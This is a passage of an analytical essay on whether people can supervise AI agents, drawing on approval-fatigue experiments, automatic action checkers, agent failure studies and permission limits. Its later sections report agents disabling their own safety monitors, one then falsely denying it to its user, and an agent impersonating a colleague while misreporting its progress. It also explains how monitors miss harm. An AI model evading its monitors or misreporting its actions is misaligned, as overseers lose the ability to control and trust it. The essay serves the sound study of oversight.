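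Hindsight also affects how investigators judge operators. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagreed, arguing that the evidence looked clear only afterwards. The US military eventually decided against disciplinary action.

Even a successful rescue may go largely unrecorded. After landing, the captain who saved the Lion Air aircraft told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB's account of what he reported doesn't mention the stabiliser. Investigators examined his flight closely because the aircraft crashed on its next one.

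## Does the argument hold for people supervising AI agents?

AI agents run commands, edit files and send messages, usually while a person remains responsible for the result. The findings about people apply to this work almost unchanged, but the calculations about the machine mostly do not. Those calculations require a divergence rate, which nobody can measure for an agent doing a task such as rewriting a payroll program.

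AI agents are most obviously like other autonomous systems in their speed and number. Suppose an agent produces 50 words of code, commands and explanation a second, and its supervisor reads four words a second. The supervisor then needs twelve and a half hours to read an hour of the agent's work, and 125 hours to read an hour's work by ten agents. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes the same limit in cyber defence, where software explains its alerts faster than any operator can read the explanations.

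### Approving almost everything

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

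That figure is weak evidence by itself, because if 97 commands in a hundred are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

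Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic system, a separate model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The system blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer protecting a live database would probably refuse more often. Some of the decline during a session may also occur because people who click quickly see more requests, so they make up more of the later responses. Even so, the 13.6% detection rate would need a very large correction to be acceptable.

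The approval rate also limits how much a reviewer can contribute. If a reviewer refuses with probability p, each decision conveys at most

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. For single actions, p is 0.03 and H is 0.19. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject 39% of the time, and H is 0.96. One decision about a plan can therefore convey five times as much of the user's judgement as one about a command.

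Many users avoid the requests altogether. In June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

### What users do examine

People who approve commands without reading them may still check the results carefully. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after 50.2% of their prompts. Most of these objections came after the agent had finished a turn, when the user could see what it had produced.

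Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

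That's plausible, but users interrupted mainly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An alert user who steers an agent well can still miss a harmful command.

The *SWE-chat* data also suggest that many faults remain despite users' objections. When users relied on the agent to write all the code, it introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, about four times the rate for code that people wrote alone. Users objected about as often in those sessions as in others. Users chose how to work, so the projects may have differed too.

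### Workload and fading skill

Developers in a November 2026 survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), said that coding agents reduced their workload. Those who found the monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. Demanding supervision could cause these approvals, or difficult code could cause both.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's argument applied to judgement instead of manual skill. People who delegate their thinking get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting an answer, which they need to do to catch an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to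 what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which companies train models on human responses and a careless approval today may teach a later model that the action was acceptable.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from chatbots and other automation. The studies of people reviewing agents mostly describe habits at one time rather than following the same reviewers for months, so the evidence for lost skill has the same gap as it did for process operators. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts thousands of scenarios in which workplace agents cause harm, and in 17.0% of them workers stop checking or judging what the agent produces. These are scenarios rather than incidents, so the percentage doesn't show how often this happens.

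Article 14 of the EU AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use, and an ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't be. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong.

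Anthropic's testers could read every request and refuse it, and about six in seven still approved the dangerous one. A company could give its overseers every power on the Act's list and get the same result. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but hardly consider whether anyone can do it at every decision.

### No known time constant

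An autopilot follows a control law whose form its designers fixed in advance, while an agent works out its course of action as it runs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats this as the main break with earlier automatic systems. Engineers can calculate how fast a pitch error doubles, but an agent's mistaken assumption may do no harm for hours and then lead to a command that deletes a database in a second. An agent's errors therefore have no doubling time, which the formula for the time budget requires.

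The best available substitute is a record of when errors start and when they become visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the error would occur at about step 18 and the failure would become visible at about step 85. The delegation model by Yan and colleagues assumes instant detection, so it leaves out most of that interval.

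In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A supervisor who read the record at the right moment could therefore have found evidence of the error. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues studied only failures. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, in which case a reviewer who stopped for each one would raise many false alarms.

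### Undoing and pausing

A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, whereas nobody can restore an aircraft to its earlier height once it has hit the ground. In Anthropic's February analysis of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A run of 1,000 actions would contain about eight. (A model made these judgements, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where undoing is unusually easy.)

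Being able to undo each action is of limited use, because somebody has to notice the mistake first and undoing it often isn't enough. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent at a simulated company had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account name back. Across the 95 failures, returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

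An agent can also usually stop and wait, so requiring consent is much safer than it would be for a fighter jet. Work is lost during the wait, evidently more than some users will accept, since they switch off the permission checks. The safety advantage shrinks when the agent acts on something that keeps moving. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate to other agents, operators have more to supervise and less time to intervene. They conclude that an operator's presence does not by itself show that there is oversight.

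### The agent's own account

A pressure gauge works independently of the pump it measures, but an agent's supervisor often relies on a summary written by the agent itself. That summary can mislead in the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island. The supervisor can also read the commands and changed files, but they are much longer than the summary.

Anthropic designed its automatic checker to avoid this dependence. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic's engineers feared that the agent might produce persuasive reasons for a bad action, and when they tried including the explanations and results, the checker did worse. But without this information, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

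### Is a person with an AI better than either alone?

Putting a person in charge of an AI system makes most sense if the two together do better than either alone. Researchers measure this with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Their 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, and few studies appear in both.

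| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

People and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means the average combined result would beat only about 36% of the better partner's results. That estimate uses only 171 of the 2026 analysis's 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

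The average combines opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, people and AI together did better than the better partner alone when that partner was the person (g = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). People who overrule a more accurate partner will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that results also varied by the kind of work, with losses in decisions and gains in creating content, and that studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect either way.

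These experiments are about doing a task together, which is a different job from supervising an agent. A supervisor whose interventions slightly lower average quality may still be worth having if one intervention prevents a disaster, even though preventing it would barely change the average. In addition, AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

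Two findings may help designers. Human–AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that people do better when they both receive explanations and learn how their decisions turned out. Someone approving an agent's commands seldom gets that feedback, since the effects of a harmful command may appear long afterwards.

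### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

If a reviewer can examine only part of an agent's work, someone has to choose which part. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a rule with two thresholds. The computer accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a person. Their simulations show diminishing returns from extra review. For instance, if the computer's confidence is accurate, a perfect reviewer corrects an error in 45% of the cases it rates at 55%, but in only 5% of those it rates at 95%.

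How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient suffered kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer with a stated confidence, and a review policy determined which answers went to a clinician. Without review, two systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of the first system's answers but only 29.6% of the second's.

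That is 96 more cases per 1,000 for a clinician to read, probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a success rate for reviewers instead of measuring it, so real clinicians might need to review more cases. A target of 76% also leaves almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

Sending reviewers fewer cases should help them stay alert as well as save them time. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a filter passes on ten actions out of every 1,000, including the dangerous one, then one in ten of the cases the reviewer sees is dangerous. But the reviewer will never see a danger that the filter misses. Conklin and colleagues propose sending people a regular sample of the cases that the computer would otherwise handle alone. They would also adjust the depth of review to how busy the operator is, though they haven't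 tested the idea. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from each user's corrections when to ask, which also still needs a trial with users.

### Slowing the agent to human pace

Limiting an agent to its supervisor's reading speed would remove the backlog. But with the reading speeds assumed earlier, the agent would run at 8% of its normal speed, and most of the reason for using it would disappear.

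Slowing the system down wouldn't restore attention either. Anthropic's testers used a system that moved at their pace, because it asked for approval before each action, and most of them still approved the dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues propose making the user stop and think only at selected points, along with staff rotation and practice to preserve skills. The high rejection rate for plans gives some support to adding these pauses, because a plan is a natural place to stop.

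### Automatic checks

Anthropic made the opposite choice in August 2026 and let its automatic checker replace most approvals by default. A fast filter first looks at each action that the fixed rules don't already allow. If the filter objects, the checker considers the action again more carefully. Anthropic's engineers measured the trade-off on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

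| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The expected-cost formula used earlier for alarms can also be used to judge the second stage. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The second stage then removes needless blocks on about 8.1% of actions but adds misses on about 0.01%, so using it is better if a missed danger does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. That could easily be true for a hobby project but false for a bank's payment system. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

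Data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. However, users choose their own mode, and their choice may depend on how risky the work is.

A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many of them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained them to remember better and built a monitor that examines the whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. Such a monitor seems better suited than single-action checks to catching errors that start early in a run but only become visible later.

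### Fixed limits on permissions

The two-stage checker estimates whether an action is dangerous. Run-time assurance is stronger because it calculates whether a safe recovery remains possible. No such calculation exists for an agent's work, but an operating system can limit which files and services the agent can reach.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific software that works this way. Its agents can edit files freely inside the user's project, but they need approval to submit a computing job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers restricted writing outside the project because an agent that could change its own configuration might change its own permissions.

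Users appear to want limits of this kind. When the November survey asked developers about giving agents more autonomy, 66% of the responses mentioned reliable work, and in 59% developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that autonomy is a design decision and needn't rise with an agent's capability. But permissions can't prevent misuse of what they allow, so an agent allowed to email customers can still email them something wrong.

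### Agents that loosen their own limits

Delegating decisions to a system assumes that it will keep to its limits. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it hadn't removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

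OpenAI suggested that this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic's engineers found a similar mistake about permission when they examined dangerous actions that their checker had let through. The checker had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Both companies' systems had trouble determining how much an instruction allowed, and a person giving a brief order may not have considered that either.

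OpenAI also has evidence of improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra was also the model running the agent that removed its monitor and then denied doing so. And if the rate of misbehaviour halves while the number of tasks triples, the number of incidents still rises by 50%.

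Unlike the complex controller in a Simplex system, OpenAI's agents were able to alter their monitor. Designers can keep the monitor and the permission settings where the agent can't access them, as *PegasusAI Studio* partly does by asking before any change to the agent's configuration. This is harder when the agent's job is to repair or move the software that contains the monitoring, because the agent then needs some access to it. A person or a separate system has to check what the agent did with that access without relying on the agent's report.
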